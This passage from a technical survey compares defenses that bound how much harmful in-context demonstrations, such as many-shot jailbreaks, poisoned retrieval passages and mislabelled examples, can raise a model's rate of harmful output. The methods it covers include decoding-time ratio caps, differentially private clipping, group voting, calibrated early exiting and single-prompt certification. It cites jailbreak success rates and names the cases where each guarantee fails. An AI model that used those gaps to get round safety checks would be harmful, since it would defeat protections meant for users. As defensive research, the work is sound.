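### Capping the ratio at decoding

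In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) try to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They compare a model with a safe one trained without access to a given work. A model is k-near access-free if no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it is under the safe model. By the ratio bound derived earlier, such a model reproduces the work at most 2^k times as often as the safe model does.

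For demonstrations, we can use the same model without demonstrations as the safe one. An algorithm that Vyas and colleagues call CP-k then works as follows. The software draws a complete answer a with the demonstrations in the prompt and computes its probability with them, D(a), and without them, N(a). It accepts the answer if D(a) ≤ M × N(a), where M = 2^k, and otherwise draws again. If it accepts a share ν of its draws, each answer takes 1/ν draws on average, and expected harm is at most

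(M / ν) × R_N

This limit is loosest for the strongest attacks, because demonstrations that change nearly every answer make ν small. With M = 2 and ν = 1%, harm could become 200 times as frequent.

A simple fallback fixes this. When the software rejects an answer, it can answer the bare request instead of drawing again with the demonstrations. An answer's probability is then at most M × N(a) from accepted draws plus N(a) from the fallback, so expected harm is at most

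(M + 1) × R_N

With M = 2, a base rate of 0.01% can rise to at most 0.03%, regardless of the number or order of demonstrations in the prompt. This bound holds without any assumptions about components or evidence.

However, demonstrations are meant to change the model's answers, and the same factor limits useful changes too. Suppose a developer uses demonstrations to teach an answer format that the model would otherwise use 1% of the time. Under the cap, the model can use that format at most 3% of the time. This is less of a problem for copyright, because a model that has never seen a particular novel can still have learned almost everything else from other books.

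Another of Vyas and colleagues' algorithms suggests a way to keep some of the learning. It trains two models on separate halves of the data, gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, and rescales the results to add up to 1. No output is then more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as under either model, where TV is the total variation distance between them. We could do the same with two prompts that each contain half of the demonstrations. If both halves show the format, the combined distribution keeps it. If only one half contains harmful demonstrations, the prompt with the other half limits the probability of harmful answers. But this protection can fail if both halves contain a harmful demonstration.

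Token-by-token limits avoid generating long answers only to reject them. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a risky model, which may have memorised copyrighted text, with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token distributions. It chooses the weights to stay as close to the risky model as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model within a budget. The per-token budgets add up to a limit K for the whole answer. The method saves unused budget from steps where the models agree. It starts with a smaller budget if the risky model assigns some prompt tokens much higher probability than the safe model does, which suggests memorised text.

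Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and the safe model. It increased computation by a factor of only 1.1 when the risky model had 70 billion parameters and the safe one 1.8 billion. The overhead would be larger for demonstrations, because the large model would have to produce the second distribution too. The budget would also have to be very small. The coin form of the KL inequality requires a K of at most 0.036 to keep expected harm below 1% from a base of 0.01%. Over 500 tokens, that is about 0.00007 per token, so demonstrations could change the answers very little.

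All these guarantees are relative to the safe model. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so the guarantee holds but does not prevent the copying. Likewise, if a request already contains a successful jailbreak, R_N is high, and limiting the effect of demonstrations will not make the answer safe. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition covers only one prompt at a time, so it guarantees nothing against a user who sends many.

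### Limiting each demonstration separately

Differential privacy limits the effect of each example rather than that of the whole set. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) splits private demonstrations into separate subsets, prompts the model with each subset, and combines the answers in a differentially private way. Combining answers is fairly easy when each is one of a few labels, but harder when they are sentences.

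*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) describes a method for generating long texts that resemble private reference texts, such as medical records. We can replace the reference texts with demonstrations. For every token, the model processes the request once with each of the n demonstrations and once with none. Each pass gives every possible next token a raw score, before conversion to a probability. The software calculates how much each demonstration changes each score, cuts off any change beyond ±c, averages the n results, and adds the average to the score without demonstrations. One demonstration can therefore move any score by at most c/n.

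Vinod and colleagues express their guarantee in terms of Rényi divergences, a family of measures that runs from KL divergence at order 1 to the largest log-ratio at infinite order. For an answer of up to T tokens, sampled at a temperature of 1, removing one reference changes the distribution by a divergence of at most α × ρ at every order α above 1, where

ρ = T × c² / (2n²)

If k demonstrations are harmful, together they can move a score by up to k × c/n, so ρ becomes k² times as large. Let R₀ be the expected harm of the same procedure with those k demonstrations left blank. Choosing the order that gives the tightest limit, we find that expected harm is at most

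exp(−(√ln(1/R₀) − k√ρ)²)

as long as k√ρ is smaller than √ln(1/R₀). Beyond that point there is no limit. The table applies the formula to eight demonstrations, a 100-token answer and an R₀ of 0.01%.

| Harmful demonstrations out of 8 | Highest expected harm, c = 1 | Highest expected harm, c = 0.125 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.07% |
| 4 | no limit | 0.12% |
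| 8 | no limit | 0.98% |

With c = 1, the guarantee is useful against one harmful demonstration but weak against two. With c = 0.125, it keeps expected harm below 1% even if all eight demonstrations are harmful, but it also limits what harmless demonstrations can teach. Together, the eight can make a token at most 1.28 times as likely. If they are meant to teach a new label that has a 1% probability without them, they can raise that probability to only 1.28%.

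A cap of c = 1 distorts ordinary text very little. Vinod and colleagues found that a reference changed more than 95% of the scores on medical records by less than about 1. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) had limited the scores themselves, not the changes, and this required a cap of about 8 to 10.

Even so, the private references improved the text only modestly. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text, the model scored 68.6% without references and about 71 to 74% with them, at a privacy level of ε = 10. Averaging is partly responsible, because the model processes each reference separately and their effects can't build on each other as they can in an ordinary prompt. This would weaken both an attack with hundreds of harmful demonstrations and a developer's own demonstrations.

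The method requires n + 1 model calls per token, and its privacy loss grows with the length of the answer. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) uses the private examples to write a few synthetic demonstrations and puts only those in later prompts. The model can then answer any number of requests without further privacy loss, because further processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that images are still a problem for methods that work with tokens, because one image corresponds to hundreds of tokens. Its method limits changes to the model's internal activations, where the privacy loss doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

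### Voting among separate groups

A few harmful demonstrations may have no effect on the result if the model answers from separate groups of demonstrations and the result is decided by vote. The idea comes from research on corrupted training data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains a separate classifier on each part of a data set and takes a majority vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies the same principle to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and adds them to the prompt. Its method divides the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

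Suppose a developer splits 20 demonstrations into ten groups of two, and the model decides for each group whether to comply with the request. If nine groups refuse and one complies, refusal leads by eight votes. A harmful demonstration can affect only its own group, and changing that group's vote reduces the lead by two. Three harmful demonstrations therefore can't change the outcome, but four could produce a tie. In general, the outcome can't change if the number of harmful demonstrations is less than half the lead.

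This certificate needs neither an evidence ceiling nor a mixture, and it holds even if each harmful demonstration completely controls its group. But it does require knowing that at most three of the 20 demonstrations are harmful. That is plausible when demonstrations come from many independent users or from a database that an attacker has only partly corrupted. The certificate does not apply to the jailbreaks that Wei et al. and Anil et al. studied, because the attacker writes all the demonstrations.

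Grouping might still help, because it prevents harmful demonstrations from accumulating in one prompt. In Wei and colleagues' tests, ten harmful demonstrations succeeded against Vicuna 87% of the time, and one succeeded 8% of the time. Suppose a developer puts each of the ten demonstrations in a separate prompt, and the system complies with a request only if at least six of the ten answers comply. If every request had an independent 8% chance of success in each prompt, the attack would succeed only about 0.004% of the time. But if 8% of requests always succeed after one demonstration and the rest always fail, the attack would still succeed 8% of the time. The average success rate with one demonstration is the same in both cases, so the developer would have to test each request repeatedly to know how much the vote helps.

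Longer answers are harder to vote on because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* gives the example of a question about the highest mountain, which "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and a full sentence can all answer correctly. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trains models on separate parts of a data set and has them vote on every token. In one test, an attack that manipulated 10% of the training data succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against an ensemble. The researchers argue that such ensembles resist practical attacks better than the certificates guarantee.

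*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the model's internal representations of different subsets of passages instead of voting on words. Its default setup retrieves eight passages, one of them corrupted, and samples subsets of three. If every subset is equally likely, 62.5% of them avoid the corrupted passage. With two corrupted passages, only 36% would avoid both. Because the subsets overlap, each bad passage can affect many of the combined results, whereas with separate groups it could affect only one.

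A stable result can still be wrong or harmful. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) applies grouped voting to software that writes programs from examples of inputs and outputs. Its certificate shows that a limited number of corrupted examples can't change which program behaviour wins, but whether that behaviour is correct is a separate condition. Similarly, if most groups would comply with a harmful request even without an attack, the vote makes compliance more stable.

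Voting across groups requires one model call per group, and in each call the model can learn only from that group's few demonstrations. If it needs 20 demonstrations to learn a task, a vote across ten groups of two may consistently produce a poor answer.

### Calibrating against the answer without context

A developer who has realistic test data can measure how often context makes answers worse and adjust the system until the average damage is acceptable. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, do this for incorrect demonstrations and misleading passages. They use the model's answer without any context as a baseline and define the loss from context as

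loss = error with context − error without context

In a classification task, the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the loss is +1 if the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference.

To limit this loss, Wynn and colleagues let the model answer before the prompt has passed through all of its layers. Halawi and colleagues had found that false demonstrations do most of their damage in the later layers, a pattern called overthinking. After each layer in the second half of the model, the software converts the internal state into probabilities for the possible labels. It returns the most probable label as soon as its probability reaches a threshold t. If no layer reaches the threshold, the software ignores the context and returns the baseline answer. It skips the first half of the layers because the models were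 often confident but wrong there.

The threshold comes from a general statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. The developer collects calibration examples, each with a question, a context and the correct answer, and chooses a limit ε on the average loss. For each candidate threshold, the procedure tests the hypothesis that the true average loss is above ε, and it keeps only the thresholds for which it rejects this hypothesis. The selected threshold keeps the average loss on new examples from the same distribution at or below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data.

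Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and somewhat looser version of the test that they use, shows how much data this takes. For a single threshold and losses between −1 and 1, the measured average must be below ε by at least

√(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 5%, this margin is 0.077. If ε is 0.05, the measured average must be −0.027 or lower, so the context must help slightly on average in the calibration data. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 0.024, and the measured average can be as high as 0.026.

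Learn-then-Test normally requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work replaced negative losses with 0, which discards the benefit of helpful context. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the limit, adding 1 to each and dividing by 2. Suppose the context corrects 20% of answers, spoils 15% and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss is −0.05, within a limit of 0.05. Setting negative losses to 0 would raise the average to 0.15, and the procedure would reject a threshold that improves the answers overall.

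They tested the method on nine tasks. Eight were classification tasks with demonstrations: three on sentiment, two on hate speech and three on sorting texts by meaning, such as news topics. The researchers made incorrect demonstrations by shuffling the labels. They also replaced the real labels with arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone", because the models had memorised many of the data sets. They ran these tasks on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a version of each that had been trained further to give early answers. The ninth task, SQuAD v2.0, consists of questions about passages, some of which contain a plausible wrong answer but not the right one. For this task they used Google's T5-Large.

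The average loss stayed within the chosen limit for every task, model and limit tested. It also stayed within the limit when the share of correct demonstrations ranged from 10% to 95%, provided that the calibration and test data had the same mix. At a limit of 0.05, rescaling reduced the number of layers the models ran by an average of 53% compared with setting negative losses to 0, and by up to 81.8% on SQuAD.

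On SQuAD, the system rarely used the fallback. It ignored 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. When it ignored a misleading passage, the baseline answer was better 71% of the time. Because it ignored so few misleading passages, most of the protection had to come from answering early or from gains on helpful passages.

Those gains can offset a lot of damage in the average. In the example above, suppose half the prompts have correct demonstrations and account for all the improvements, while the other half have incorrect demonstrations and account for all the damage. Incorrect demonstrations then spoil 30% of the answers in their half, but the average loss over all prompts is still −0.05. Wynn and colleagues found in practice that the loss on incorrect demonstrations alone could exceed the limit, even with the more cautious method that sets negative losses to 0. They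 state that the guarantee does not cover this group by itself or worst-case prompts.

The guarantee applies only if new prompts come from the calibration distribution. They do not when an attacker sends only harmful demonstrations and chooses them after the developer has fixed the threshold. Calibrating on known attacks would help only against similar attacks. The experiments measured wrong labels and short wrong answers, not compliance with dangerous requests. Wynn and colleagues warn that their threshold may work less well for long answers, where a model might be highly confident of only one or two tokens in a harmful response.

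### Certifying a single prompt

The remaining option is to bound the probability of a harmful answer to one complete prompt, including its demonstrations. The Clopper–Pearson limits described earlier do this by sampling, but they need many samples. Nazeri and colleagues gave each test a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens and observed no harmful answers, yet their upper limits, with 95% confidence, ranged from 3.8% to 28%. The 3.8% limit corresponds to roughly 95 very short answers, and the 28% limit to only about 11 long ones.

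Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a lower bound that holds with certainty. They assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which every branch adds a token. If a search finds several harmful paths, none of which is the beginning of another, the sum of their probabilities can't exceed the true probability of harm.

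The search can use any rule of thumb without affecting this guarantee. The paper's search compares the model's internal activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then prioritizes paths that are probable and similar to the harmful ones. The lower bounds it found were tiny. For a question about robbing a bank, the lower bound for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was at most about one in 700,000, while the upper limits from sampling were about 10%. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a question about making an explosive, the highest lower bound was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the upper limits were about 26%.

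A lower bound on the risk can't certify that a prompt is safe, although it can reveal that the prompt is dangerous. If the search finds harmful answers with a total probability of 5%, the prompt violates a 1% limit. If it finds harmful answers with a total probability of one in a million, the true risk could still be 90%, because the search may have missed most of them. Searching longer can only raise the bound. To certify safety, the developer must show that nearly all the probability belongs to harmless answers.

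*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of harmful output. The program always explores the most probable unfinished answer next and uses an automatic test to classify each complete answer. If it has found harmless answers with a total probability of 60% and harmful ones with 15%, the remaining 25% is unexplored, so the probability of harm is between 15% and 40%. These bounds have no sampling error, and the researchers prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer model calls to resolve every sequence above a chosen probability.

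They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. The table shows how many of 300 prompts they could classify for two of the models.

| Model and task | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Qwen3-4B, toxic text | 54 | 142 | 104 |
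| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |

In the last row, a program that sampled answers with the same budget found only 34 risky prompts and no safe ones. Wadhwa and colleagues also built a faster version of Nazeri and colleagues' method. This version certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did and, as expected, none as safe.

But a 10% threshold is far above the limits discussed earlier, and BEAVER would need different settings to certify much lower ones. To save memory, the program may drop up to 1% of the probability at each step and count it as unresolved. A single such cut at the first token could make a limit of 0.01% impossible to certify. The answers in these two tests were also at most 32 tokens long, and each prompt took about two minutes.

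Longer answers make certifying safety much harder. A typical 500-token answer can be as improbable as the 500-token prompt in the earlier example, about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, and no program could examine enough such answers to cover 90% of the total probability. Proving danger can be easier because a harmful beginning may be enough to count every answer that starts with it as harmful, but after a harmless beginning the program has to keep looking. The result also depends on the automatic test, the model's unmodified probabilities at a temperature of 1, and access to those probabilities, which commercial interfaces may not provide.

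One BEAVER experiment used prompts with five demonstrations, each a name with its email address, followed by a sixth name. An answer counted as a violation if it contained an address from a collection of leaked emails. The researchers added various adversarial instructions to these prompts and tested a random sample of 300. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address. This certificate is a lower limit on the share of risky prompts, so it is one-sided in the same way as Nazeri and colleagues' bound, but at the level of prompts.

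A certificate for one prompt doesn't cover a prompt with one demonstration changed, and nobody can test every possible set of demonstrations. Capping the ratio at decoding would reduce this problem, because the developer could then test the bare request. For example, if none of 3,000 answers is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the expected harm of that request is at most about 0.1%. With M = 2 and the fallback described earlier, no set of demonstrations could then raise the expected harm above about 0.3%. The developer would still need a separate test for each request, and an attacker who can reword the request may find one that is harmful without any demonstrations.
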